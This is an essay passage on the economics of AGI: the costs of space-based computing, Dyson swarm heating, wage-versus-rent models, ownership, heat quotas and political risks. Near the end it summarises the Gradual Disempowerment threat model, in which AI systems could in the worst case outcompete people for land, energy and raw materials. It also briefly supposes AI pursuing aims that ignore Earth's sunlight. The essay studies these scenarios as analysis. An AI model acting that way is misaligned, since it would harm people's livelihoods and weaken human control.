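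Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think $200 per kilogram is possible by about 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Going from $1,800 to $200 takes almost ten such doublings, starting from about 400 tonnes:

$$400\ \text{t} \times 2^{9.85} \approx 370{,}000\ \text{t}$$

That is about 1,800 flights of SpaceX's new Starship rocket, or 180 a year for a decade, if each carries 200 tonnes. Regulators have approved or cleared about 145 a year so far, and Starship has reached orbit twice, according to Canales. The price trend comes from smaller rockets, so it may not continue with Starship.

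SpaceX says its goal of launching 100 GW of computing a year would require thousands of launches annually. At 10 kg per kilowatt, the goal would take 5,000 flights carrying 200 tonnes each. The 145 flights cleared so far could launch about 3 GW a year, while the average power use of data centres on Earth is likely to grow by about 11 GW a year to 2030. Computing in orbit is therefore unlikely to relieve local grids or water supplies much in the next few years.

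### Radiation, repairs, debris and delay

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Google's chips in a proton beam and found that they tolerated radiation well. The expected dose in orbit, behind shielding, is about 750 rad over five years. The chips' memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rad, but no chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rad.

Silent errors, in which a particle changes a result without being detected, are a bigger problem. The measured rate implies about nine a year per chip, or roughly one in three million answers if a chip produces one a second. That hardly matters for a chatbot, but a training run on 10,000 chips would have an error about every six minutes, and a single error can spread through the whole calculation. The researchers say the effect on training needs more study.

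Technicians replace broken chips on Earth, but in orbit the simplest solution is to launch spares. If 5% of the chips failed each year, the computing power of a satellite without spares would average about 12% below its initial level over five years, which is tolerable for a machine that would be out of date by then.

Debris is harder to deal with because it affects everyone who uses the same orbits. A million satellites would be almost 60 times as many as there are now, and fragments from one collision can cause more collisions. Canales reports that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km, but that SpaceX plans to put nearly all of them higher. If each satellite lasted five years, SpaceX would have to dispose of about 550 a day.

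SpaceX asked to put some dead satellites in disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun, but the FCC wanted more data first. The FCC also declined to do an environmental review, saying it had no authority over rocket emissions, according to РБК-Україна's *SpaceX хоче вивести на орбіту мільйон супутників Starmind*.

Communication delays limit which work can move into space. Google wants its satellites to follow the line between day and night, where they would be in sunlight almost all the time. A user on the equator at midday would be a quarter of the way round the world from them, which would add a delay of up to about 40 milliseconds each way. That is fine for answering questions but awkward for controlling a fast-moving robot.

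Satellites that train a model together also need links of about 10 terabits per second, at least a hundred times faster than today's commercial laser links between satellites. Laser beams spread with distance, so Google proposes flying 81 satellites within a kilometre of a central one, with neighbours only 100 to 200 metres apart. A laboratory test reached 0.8 terabits per second in each direction across a short gap.

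### Why the first expansion would use the Earth

None of these obstacles looks permanent, and AI systems that could do engineering research might overcome them quickly. Bardi could therefore be right about where most computers end up. But people could lose land before then, because a growing economy would use the cheapest sites first, and factories, mines and power lines are already on Earth.

| Stage | Power | Doublings from today's 20 TW |
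|---|---|---|
| Solar panels fill the space available without farmland | 100 TW | 2.3 |
| Fusion heat warms the Earth by 3 °C | 2,000 TW | 6.6 |
| Shulman's million watts per person | 8,000 TW | 8.6 |
| Collectors in space take 1% of the Sun's output | 3.9 trillion TW | 37 |

If energy use doubled every two years, the first stage would take less than five years and the last would take about 75. Moving to space could protect farmland only if it began within the first few doublings.

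Launching everything from Earth couldn't work on this scale. At Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, 100 TW of satellites would weigh a billion tonnes, which would take five million Starship flights. If the satellites lasted five years, replacing them would take a million flights a year. Building and flying enough rockets would be a much greater difficulty than the energy in their fuel. A Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane, and the 200 tonnes of satellites it carried would collect that much energy in about a month.

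The machines would have to make most of their equipment from material already in space. Bardi suggests mining the Moon for silicon and aluminium, and asteroids for iron and nickel. But the first lunar factories would need thousands of tonnes of machinery from Earth. Expanding into space would therefore increase demand for mines and power on Earth until the factories could build copies of themselves.

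Low orbit also has less room than the deserts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the band of orbits along the day-night line to hold terawatts of computing, while deserts could supply about 100 TW. Low orbit only partly solves the problem of waste heat. The Earth fills about 29% of the sky at an altitude of 650 km, so a satellite that radiated equally in all directions would send that share of its heat back to Earth. Higher orbits avoid both limits but cost more to reach.

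Computers are also the easiest part of the economy to move into space, since their output can be sent back to Earth as light. But most of the growth in Binder's model is in heavy industry, and much of what that industry makes would be useful mainly on Earth. Most of the competition for land could therefore remain even if every computer were moved into space.

Power from orbit could still limit the rent that machines' owners would pay for farmland, but only if it were almost as cheap as power from the ground. As in the wheat example, each extra dollar per megawatt-hour for orbital power would let an owner pay another $876 a year for a hectare, while the farmer could pay only $250. Once machines had filled the deserts, the farmer could keep the field only if orbital power cost at most 29 cents per megawatt-hour more than power from panels on the field. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram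 and the weight of Starlink satellites, launch alone costs about $92 per megawatt-hour.

### How a Dyson swarm would affect the Earth

A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical set of collectors around the Sun that captures much or all of its light. How it might affect the Earth depends on whether it is inside or outside the Earth's orbit.

A swarm inside the Earth's orbit would block sunlight. It would also give off heat, because collectors that use their energy for computing must eventually radiate all of it away, as *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains. If the swarm surrounded the Sun completely and radiated evenly, the Earth would still receive about 1,360 W per square metre, but as infrared instead of visible light. The planet wouldn't freeze, but crops would die without visible light. If the swarm blocked only a tenth of the sunlight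 but directed its heat away from the Earth, the planet would cool by 7.5 °C before feedbacks, according to the balance formula.

The Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun could leave a gap for the Earth and lose almost none of the light. Whether AI systems would leave that gap depends on their aims.

A swarm outside the Earth's orbit would not block sunlight, but infrared from its inner side would warm the planet. Peters (2025) calculated this effect for solar panels in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. A complete swarm outside the Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 °C (Universe Today, *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*). A complete sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun would reach about 400 K, and its panels could convert at most 25% of the light (pv magazine).

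Peters therefore proposes a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, with panels covering 22% of its surface. It would produce 15.6 trillion TW of electricity, 4% of the Sun's output, and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. It would need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon.

A rough energy balance suggests that the warming depends on which side of the panels radiates the heat. Sunlight at that distance is about 300 W per square metre. If the panels used their electricity on the spot and radiated equally from both faces, each face would give off about 170 W per square metre. With such panels covering 22% of the sky, the Earth would gain about 37 W per square metre and warm by about 11 °C before feedbacks. A thousandfold rise in energy use on the ground would cause as much warming.

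Peters gives the panels a black outer coating to keep them cool. This would send more of the heat outwards, which probably explains his lower figure. In this rough balance, the warming would stay below 3 °C only if no more than about 15% of the heat left through the inner face.

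## Wages, rents and the price of food when land and energy are scarce

A machine economy would probably grow on Earth for its first decades, so people would have to compete with its owners for land and energy. Most people live on their wages. Whether they could still afford food would depend on how much AGI lowered those wages and raised farmland rents.

### Wages when land is fixed

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that people's wages could fall too low to keep them alive. Economists call the wage that just buys food and other necessities the subsistence wage. Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's yearly output, *Y*:

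$$Y = A\,L^a K^b W^c \qquad (a + b + c = 1)$$

*L* is labour, which includes AGI systems as well as people because AGI can do the same work. *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. *W* is land, though it can stand for any fixed factor. *A* is the level of technology, or how much the economy produces from given inputs. The exponents measure how much output responds to each input, so 1% more labour raises output by *a*%.

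If labour, capital and land all doubled, as though there were a second Earth, output would double too. But nobody can double the land, and if only labour and capital doubled, output would less than double.

In a competitive market, employers bid for workers until the wage, *w*, equals what one more worker adds to output:

$$w = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial L} = aAL^{a-1}K^bW^c = a\,\frac{Y}{L}$$

Suppose that *a* = 0.6, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, and that AGI multiplies labour and capital by 1,000. Output rises by a factor of 1,000<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 500. But there are 1,000 times as many workers, so output per worker halves, and so does the wage. Technology would have to double to keep the wage level.

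Landowners can charge what one more hectare adds to output, so the rent *r* is *cY/W*. Dividing the wage by the rent gives

$$\frac{w}{r} = \frac{a}{c} \cdot \frac{W}{L}$$

Technology does not change the ratio of wages to rents, because it raises both by the same proportion. If labour grows a thousandfold on the same land, the wage falls a thousandfold relative to rent, however much technology improves. The table shows this, with each figure given as a multiple of its starting value.

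| What changes besides a thousandfold rise in labour | Output | Wage | Rent | Wage divided by rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63 | 0.06 | 63 | 0.001 |
| Capital grows a thousandfold | 500 | 0.5 | 500 | 0.001 |
| Capital grows a thousandfold, technology doubles | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Capital grows a thousandfold, technology improves tenfold | 5,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.001 |

If only labour grows, wages fall by 94%. Barnett thinks wages could fall like this soon after AGI, because the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would require extensive planning and many permits. But AGI could also help build railways, so capital would probably catch up.

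When capital keeps pace with labour, the wage grows at the rate

$$g_w = g_A - c\,g_L$$

where *g<sub>A</sub>* and *g<sub>L</sub>* are the growth rates of technology and labour. If labour and capital doubled every two years, their continuously compounded growth rate would be about 35% a year, and technology would have to improve by 3.5% a year to keep wages level. Productivity in rich countries has lately grown by about 1% a year, but AGI would speed up research as well as production.

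Barnett accepts that wages might rise for many years but expects them to fall eventually, because technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This is a good argument about the very long run, but it has little bearing on the next century. With these exponents, technology would have to improve only 32-fold to keep wages level through fifty doublings of labour and capital. The stronger reason to worry about the next hundred years is the ratio of wages to rents.

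### The odds that Barnett gives

Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These numbers come from his judgement of how soon AGI will arrive, how fast it will multiply and how long technology will keep ahead, not from the formula. He also allows for laws that protect workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and a period in which few would trust AGI to govern or manage.

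His forecast of wages below subsistence depends on AGI removing a historical floor on wages. When wages fell too low in a poor farming society, some workers starved, labour became scarcer and wages recovered. If AGI systems do the same work, the supply of labour doesn't shrink when people die. Wages could then fall as low as the cost of running an AGI system, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

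### Why food depends on rents

Barnett's formula describes an economy with only one product, so a worker whose wage halves can buy half as much of everything. Real goods need very different amounts of land. Wheat needs a lot and a film needs almost none, so the price of wheat would follow rents much more closely.

A worker who earns $10,000 a year could rent 40 hectares of farmland at $250 a hectare, the rent in the earlier wheat example. Growing enough wheat to feed one person takes a fifteenth of a hectare, or about 670 square metres. If the wage fell a thousandfold relative to rent, the worker could rent only 400 square metres, too little to feed one person, even if technology had doubled and the wage still bought as many films as ever. Someone who earns $1,000 a year would run short of land after only a 60-fold rise in labour.

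Higher yields would weaken this result. World cereal yields have roughly tripled since 1961, and if they tripled again, the worker would need only 220 of those 400 square metres. Masley, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that American farmers sold an area the size of Colorado between 2000 and 2024 and grew more food than ever on the rest. But photosynthesis limits how much a field can yield, and a fast-growing machine economy's demand for land could rise much faster than yields ever have.

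Making food from electricity would help more. If a hectare of solar panels could feed 200 people, as estimated earlier, one person's food would take 50 square metres. Labour would then have to grow 8,000-fold before that land cost a worker's whole wage, not counting the equipment.

The model also treats all land alike, but machines could be put in deserts before they took up wheat fields. That would hold down farm rents for the first few doublings of labour. But a thousandfold rise takes ten doublings, and if energy use grew in proportion, it would reach 20,000 TW, far more than the Earth could supply or safely shed as heat. So labour could grow that much on Earth only if machines became much more energy-efficient.

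### How easily other inputs replace land

In Barnett's formula, landowners always receive the same share of income, 10% in the example. This follows from an assumption about how easily companies can use machines and workers instead of land. A more general formula lets that vary:

$$Y = A\left[0.9\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + 0.1\,W^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *X* is labour and capital together, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If rents rise by 1% relative to the cost of labour and capital, companies use about σ% less land for each unit of *X*. Barnett's formula is the case in which σ approaches 1. The table shows what happens if labour and capital grow a thousandfold while technology stays the same.

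| Ease of replacing land | Output | Wage | Rent | Landowners' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (σ = 0.5) | 10 times | 1/10,000 | 98 times | 99% |
| Barnett's assumption (σ = 1) | 500 times | 1/2 | 500 times | 10% |
| Easy (σ = 2) | 820 times | 9/10 | 29 times | 0.4% |

The most important assumption in the model is how easily other inputs can replace land. Wages fall by a tenth if replacement is easy and almost vanish if it is hard. Land for offices is easy to replace because builders can add floors, but land for solar power is hard to replace because panels shade one another. Nuclear or fusion power would use much less land, but the Earth's capacity to radiate heat would then become the fixed factor.

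### What comparative advantage proves

Many economists answer fears about AI and jobs with the principle of comparative advantage. It holds that two producers can gain by trading, even if one is better at everything, if each specializes in the work it is relatively better at. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith applies this principle to AI that outperforms people at every task.

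In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing power could produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Using it to see a patient would waste $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient. As long as computing power is limited, some work is left for people, and in a very rich society it might pay well.

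Now suppose computers become plentiful enough to do all the valuable engineering and see every patient as well, and competition brings the price of computing down to $10 an hour. The human doctor does a fifth as much as the AI, so nobody would pay the doctor more than $2 an hour. The doctor still has a comparative advantage in medicine and still has a job, but might not earn enough to buy food.

Smith replies that more AI would make society richer, which would raise demand for AI and keep increasing its opportunity cost without limit. But total spending on computing has risen for decades while the price of each calculation has fallen. He also notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. Computing has still become cheaper, because each new factory makes chips that do far more.

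Comparative advantage shows that people could still find something useful to do, but it doesn't guarantee that their wages will stay above any particular level. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that it doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* argues that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is powerful enough. Textbook examples, for instance, assume that each country has a fixed number of workers, but an AI company can make more AI workers.

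Smith is less optimistic than his essay's title suggests. Limited computing power protects people because they don't need it, but they do need energy. If companies could keep turning more energy into more computing, with no other limit, they might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith writes in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* (2026) that this competition for natural resources was the real point of his earlier essay. He and Barnett disagree mainly about how soon energy and land will be the only limits on AI.

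### People and horses

A worker can keep a comparative advantage and still lose its livelihood, as horses did. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling loads, the work where they fell least far behind engines. But suppose lorries made haulage so cheap that a horse's work was worth $1 a day, while its stable, feed and care cost $1.50. Its owner would lose 50 cents a day by keeping it.

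According to Smith, people's time and urban land for stables became too valuable to spend on horses, while feed was not the main problem because it became cheaper over the period. As with horses, a person's work could keep some value while the land and energy they needed became worth more to somebody else.

*What about the horses*, a reply to Barnett, gives three reasons why people should do better than horses did. People and AI systems aren't perfect substitutes, whereas horses and engines were. People can also use new technology and capital, which horses couldn't. Finally, people own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

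The point about substitution is the most important for wages. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* explains that machines able to produce everything alone could still raise wages if people added something to their work. Suppose output is

$$Y = K + L + 2\sqrt{KL}$$

where *K* is machines and *L* is people. Machines can produce without people, but the last term means that the two do better together. The wage is 1 + √(*K/L*), so if the number of machines per person rises from 100 to 400, the wage rises from 11 to 21. Workers' share of output meanwhile falls from 9% to 5%.

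Waiters, nurses and musicians might be in this position if customers still want a person to do the work. There is less reason to expect this of accountants. The formula also leaves out land, so it doesn't account for food becoming more expensive as land becomes scarce. A waiter whose wage doubled could buy less food than before if the price of food tripled.

The point about technology is weaker, because AGI could use the same tools. People's ownership of AI systems matters a great deal, but mainly to the owners. Someone with nothing to sell but their work benefits only if the owners buy that work or share their income.

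### The cost of replacing a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out how wages would behave if computing power could do any job. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while literature and hospitality may be supplementary.

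Machines would eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. If people kept one essential task to themselves, output of everything else would grow until that task held the economy back, and it would then pay to automate it. With one kind of worker, and all work a bottleneck, output becomes

$$Y = P(Q + qH)$$

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the number of people, *q* is the computing power needed to replace one of them, and *P* is what each unit of computing power produces. A person adds *Pq* to output, so the wage is exactly what it would cost to do the job with computers. Suppose *P* is $1, *q* is 10,000 and there are 100 people. Each earns $10,000. When *Q* is 1 million, people receive half of all income, and when it is 1 billion they receive 0.1%, though their wage hasn't changed.

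People might keep some supplementary work permanently, but it wouldn't pay more than this limit. If it did, a company would save money by automating it.

Binder's prices for robots and servers give a rough idea of how low the limit on wages could be. His server costs about $3,300 for each worker it replaces. If it lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, that comes to about $860 a year, plus $80 for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. An office worker could therefore earn no more than about $940 a year once servers were plentiful. The limit for a manual worker is higher, about $3,100, because replacing one also takes a robot. Binder's computing estimate could be off by a factor of 100 in either direction, so the office worker's limit could be anywhere from $9 to $94,000 a year.

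A wage of $940 would be disastrous in a rich country, but it would still buy wheat at today's prices. It could no longer buy wheat if farmland rented for more than about $14,000 a hectare. The solar company in the wheat example could afford to pay only $3,500 a hectare in rent, while the company that used the power for its own accelerators could afford $200,000.

Restrepo finds that average wages after AGI would be at least as high as before. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce as they used to and earn their old wages. As he acknowledges, this argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone that needed farmland would have to outbid the machine economy for it, which in Barnett's example means paying 500 times the old rent.

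Robin Hanson's earlier model, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), has a harsher outcome, in which economic growth could become ten or more times faster while wages fall as quickly as computer prices. At that rate, if computer prices halved every two years, a wage of $20 an hour would fall to about 63 cents in ten years. In his 2001 version, *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, computers first raise wages by doing a few jobs that help people with the rest. Wages fall once computers are cheap enough to take over most jobs.

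In Restrepo's basic model, wages stop falling because each unit of computing power ends up producing a constant amount. He also considers an economy in which AI does scientific research and each unit produces more as knowledge grows. Wages would then rise too, though more slowly than output. This is close to Smith's view, but it again requires technology to keep improving and land not to run short.

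### Machines, capital and landowners

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, treat machine labour as a perfect substitute for human labour, as Barnett does. They find that adding machine workers at first moves income from workers to owners of capital. If one more machine lowers the hourly wages of 100,000 workers by one cent, owners of capital gain $1,000 an hour.

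If people can then build more capital quickly, wages return to their old level. Workers receive a shrinking share of a growing economy but are no poorer. But if production also needs land or other natural resources that nobody can make, wages eventually fall and the owners of those resources take the gains.

Workers could lose out even if production didn't need scarce land, because they need land to live on. In an example from Korinek and Stiglitz, rich owners might occupy the centre of a city and leave workers with cheaper homes and longer journeys, even though the workers' wages still bought as many manufactured goods as before. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the human population would probably fall because couples decided they couldn't afford the space and schooling they wanted for their children, rather than because people starved.

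The table compares the assumptions that lead to these different results.

| Model | How AI replaces people | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Helps people at first, then takes over most jobs | Can fall as fast as computer prices |
| Korinek and Stiglitz | Does the same work as people | Recover if capital catches up, but fall if land or resources are scarce |
| Smith | Does everything better, but computing power is limited | Can rise, unless AI uses up the energy people need |
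| Barnett | Does the same work as people, on fixed land | Fall once technology stops improving fast enough |
| Restrepo | Can do any job, at a cost in computing power | Approach that cost |

### Falling wages and rising incomes

Wages are only one source of income. Suppose Barnett's economy originally produces 100 units a year, with people doing all the work. The table breaks down its income before and after labour and capital grow a thousandfold, with no change in technology.

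| Source of income | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People's work | 60 | 30 |
| AGI systems' work | 0 | 30,000 |
| Capital | 30 | 15,000 |
| Land | 10 | 5,000 |

People's wages fall by half, but their total income rises 500-fold if they own the land, the capital and the AGI systems. Even without the income from capital and AGI systems, their wages and land rents together rise from 70 to about 5,000. Restrepo argues more generally that AGI would make people richer as a group, even without the income from computers, because they own the scarce land.

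A group can grow richer while many of its members grow poorer. If a worker owned one hectare, their wages would fall from $10,000 to $5,000, but their rent income would rise from $250 to $125,000. A worker with no land would lose $5,000. Owning machines is less reliable than owning land, because the return on each machine also halves. Someone who owned a fixed number of machines and spent all the income from them would become poorer, while a shareholder in companies that kept reinvesting could become very rich.

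Barnett is broadly optimistic about people's welfare because he expects investments, government support and charity to replace wages. However, people could lose their property through seizure or revolution.

### Food and machines on the same electricity

By the earlier estimates, growing one person's food from electricity would take about 500 W, while Binder's server uses 92 W for each office worker it replaces. If computers became so cheap that electricity was their only significant cost, the office worker's wage would equal the price of 92 W. That wage would buy 18% of the worker's food however much electricity cost, because the wage and the cost of the food would both be proportional to the price of electricity. A manual worker's wage would buy 68%, because the server and robot together use about 340 W.

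Better technology would make the comparison worse for people, because chips could become a couple of hundred times more efficient, but no food factory could feed a person on less than the 100 W that a body uses. For now, the cost of the machines themselves keeps the wage limit well above the price of electricity.

### When people would be outbid for food

The models lead to hunger only if all of these conditions hold:

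- Machines can do almost any job, and few customers will pay more for a human being.
- Machines are cheap and numerous enough to keep wages close to the cost of replacing a worker.
- The machine economy wants farmland, or the electricity that makes food, because deserts, nuclear plants and space can't supply it more cheaply.
- Rents and energy prices rise faster than growers can reduce the land and energy that each meal needs.
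- The people concerned have little income apart from wages.
- Governments let the highest bidder have the land and the food.

Poor people have lost resources through markets before. Smith mentions a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. It is thought to have been worse because farmers were growing cash crops. Wealthier buyers far away could pay more for what the land produced than the people who lived on it could.

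Landless people in poor countries would be in danger long before labour had grown a thousandfold. In the wheat example, rent makes up about a third of the price. If solar companies bid farmland rents up to $3,500 a hectare and the farmer's other costs stayed the same, wheat would cost about five times as much. A family that spends a tenth of its income on grain could pay that, but one that spends half couldn't, even if its wages hadn't fallen.

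## Ownership, taxes and politics as limits on what machines can take

A family whose wages no longer buy wheat can still eat if it owns land, receives a share of other people's rents or has a government that feeds it. If every AI system obeys its owner and the law, what machines take from people depends on who owns the machines and what the law lets the owners do.

### Who would own the land and the machines

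Private owners and governments already hold nearly all farmland, and companies and states own power stations. But nobody owns the Earth's capacity to shed heat, and no state owns the high seas or outer space.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect ownership to become extremely unequal. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that the rich pull ever further ahead because they save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich bought more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can use the hammers, they argue, this no longer happens, and almost all income goes to the owners of capital.

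Many people would start with little capital. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes score 0.42, wealth 0.75 and holdings of public shares over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. Owning a cheap house wouldn't help much, because most of its value comes from the building and the neighbourhood. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

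Suppose two groups each begin with half of all capital, which earns 30% a year. The first reinvests 90% of its income and the second 50%, so their capital grows by 27% and 15% a year. After 20 years the second group is 16 times as rich as it was at the start, but it owns only 12% of the capital. After 50 years it owns 0.7%. It could buy far more of anything that factories make, but the first group would outbid it for more and more of a fixed supply of land.

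Trammell and Patel conclude that a global tax on capital, with much higher rates for the richest, is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. Poor countries would need it most, since cheap labour would no longer help them catch up. The tax would need worldwide agreement, and they see no obvious way to get it.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes both the claim that labour's share of income will fall to zero and the claim that only a global capital tax would help. It also lists questions that the debate tends to conflate, including who really pays a tax. That question matters here because investors can respond to a capital tax by building less or building abroad, but nobody can move land. A country could therefore tax land without waiting for the rest of the world.

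Ben Thompson also replies to the essay in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, he finds it contradictory to assume that AI can do everything while property law stays stable. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi complains more generally that people in these debates leave key assumptions unstated. Thompson is right that property law might not last, but its collapse would hardly help a family living on the rent from ten hectares.

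### A constant share of a much larger economy

In the interview published by Wiblin and Harris, Carl Shulman is not worried that people whose labour isn't valuable would be poor, because governments already redistribute a large part of what their economies produce. If output grew a hundredfold and governments kept redistributing the same percentage, everyone could be rich.

World output is now about $14,000 per person per year, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to $1.4 million. Redistributing 20% would give everyone $280,000 a year, and even 1% would give them $14,000.

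Land would also cost more, but in Barnett's formula rents rise in proportion to output, so a fixed percentage of output is enough to rent the same amount of land. If landowners receive 10% of all income, people could rent a tenth of the land with 1% of output. Growing enough wheat for eight billion people would take about 4% of the world's ice-free land, which people could rent with 0.4% of output. If land is hard to replace and landowners receive 99% of income, people would need about 4% of output to rent the same land.

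Most governments already redistribute far more than that. A fixed payment would be much less safe, because $14,000 a year rents half as much land each time rents double. The law would therefore need to promise people a percentage of output or rents.

The main disagreement is about whether governments would keep paying. Shulman expects democracies to redistribute more than they do now. Taxes on work and investment discourage both, but once natural resources limit the economy, a government can auction those resources with little loss of output. In his example, a voter who could earn $500,000 a year from work or receive $100 million from land and resource revenue would have an obvious reason to support redistribution.

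Shulman is less confident about dictatorships. Norway and Alaska share oil revenue widely, but in other places a small elite steals most of it. A ruler with robot police and soldiers would also have less reason to fear the population. Shulman thinks emigration could protect people, since such a ruler might lose little by letting them leave. But another country would have to admit them, and its citizens might not want to divide their resource income among more people.

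### Dividing the right to release heat

Shulman suggests that if heat limits the economy, states could receive quotas for releasing it. They might share out the total by population, roughly equally, by past economic contribution, or by some mixture of these.

Suppose they agree on a limit of 400 TW of new heat, 20 times what people release now. That much heat would warm the Earth by about 0.6 °C, including feedbacks. Divided equally among eight billion people, the limit comes to 50 kW each. The table shows roughly how much of the 400 TW four countries would each receive under different rules.

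| Rule for dividing 400 TW | India | United States | Canada | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 73 TW | 17 TW | 2 TW | 0.3 TW |
| Land area, excluding Antarctica | 10 TW | 28 TW | 30 TW | 0.002 TW |
| Size of economy today | 14 TW | 100 TW | 8 TW | 2 TW |

If states divided the quota by land area, Singapore couldn't cover even its present electricity use. The United States would receive six times as much if the quota were divided by economic size rather than by population. Countries would therefore strongly dispute the formula, and the most powerful ones would gain most from rejecting equal shares.

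A quota should count the new heat from each source rather than the electricity it provides. By the earlier estimates, a kilowatt of electricity would use up 3 kW of quota if it came from a fission plant, 1.25 kW if it came from panels on bright desert, and almost none if it came from wind. Countries could sell quota they didn't need. If a country used 5 kW per person and sold the other 45 kW at one cent per kilowatt-hour, it would earn about $3,900 per person each year. The money would go to the government, though, and a corrupt government could keep it from its citizens.

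Shulman doesn't say who would measure the heat. An international agency could inspect power stations, much as inspecters check nuclear material today. It couldn't rely on measurements of the whole planet, because scientists know the Earth's energy balance only to within about 0.1 W per square metre, or 50 TW. But satellites can detect large solar farms and the warm plumes from power stations. To hide 10 TW of heat, a state would have to conceal more than 3,000 large reactors.

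Stopping a violation would be harder than detecting it. Suppose one state refuses to join, releases 10 TW and doubles its energy use every two years. After ten years it would release 320 TW, and everyone else would have to cut from 390 TW to 80 TW to stay within the limit. Other states could block its trade, but a fully automated country with its own mines and factories might need little from abroad. If so, they would have to pay it to stop, threaten force or accept the warming. Sanctions would work best in the first few years, while the country still needed foreign chips and machinery.

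Shulman expects some governments to attract industry by allowing what others forbid, and gives the United Arab Emirates as a likely example. He considers military rivalry the strongest pressure against holding back, but thinks the great powers could agree to slow down if they first found a way to limit the fear that one of them would gain a decisive military lead.

The high seas and space raise a similar problem because a leading power could occupy them without entering anyone's territory. Shulman therefore wants countries to secure treaty promises in advance. The Netherlands, for example, has bargaining power now because it makes machines that are essential for advanced chips.

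### When governments no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how governments could stop providing for people even if no AI system rebelled. They argue that economies and states have served people largely because they needed people's work and cooperation. AI could remove that need in several steps:

1. Companies replace workers with cheaper AI, and competitors that keep their workers lose business.
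2. Wages, now about 60% of American GDP, shrink. People then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
3. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers. Educating people and keeping them healthy no longer brings in much revenue.
4. Machines replace police and soldiers, who could have refused to fire on a crowd. Better surveillance also lets governments stop protests before they grow.
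5. The companies that profit use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them grow further.

In the worst case, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could itself weaken people politically, because citizens would depend on government payments instead of the government depending on their taxes.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government funded by AI companies to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or minerals. Such a state can fund itself without educating its people or helping them earn more. AI could make this worse than oil does, since oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries.

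Autocrats with large resource incomes don't always neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Drago and Laine cite research by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that a credible threat of revolt leads autocrats to build welfare states, especially in Oman. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that threat, so they think a country probably has to be a democracy to escape the curse.

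Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. It already had a stable democracy, working courts and an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite other research, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Rich democracies would enter a machine economy in a position more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's.

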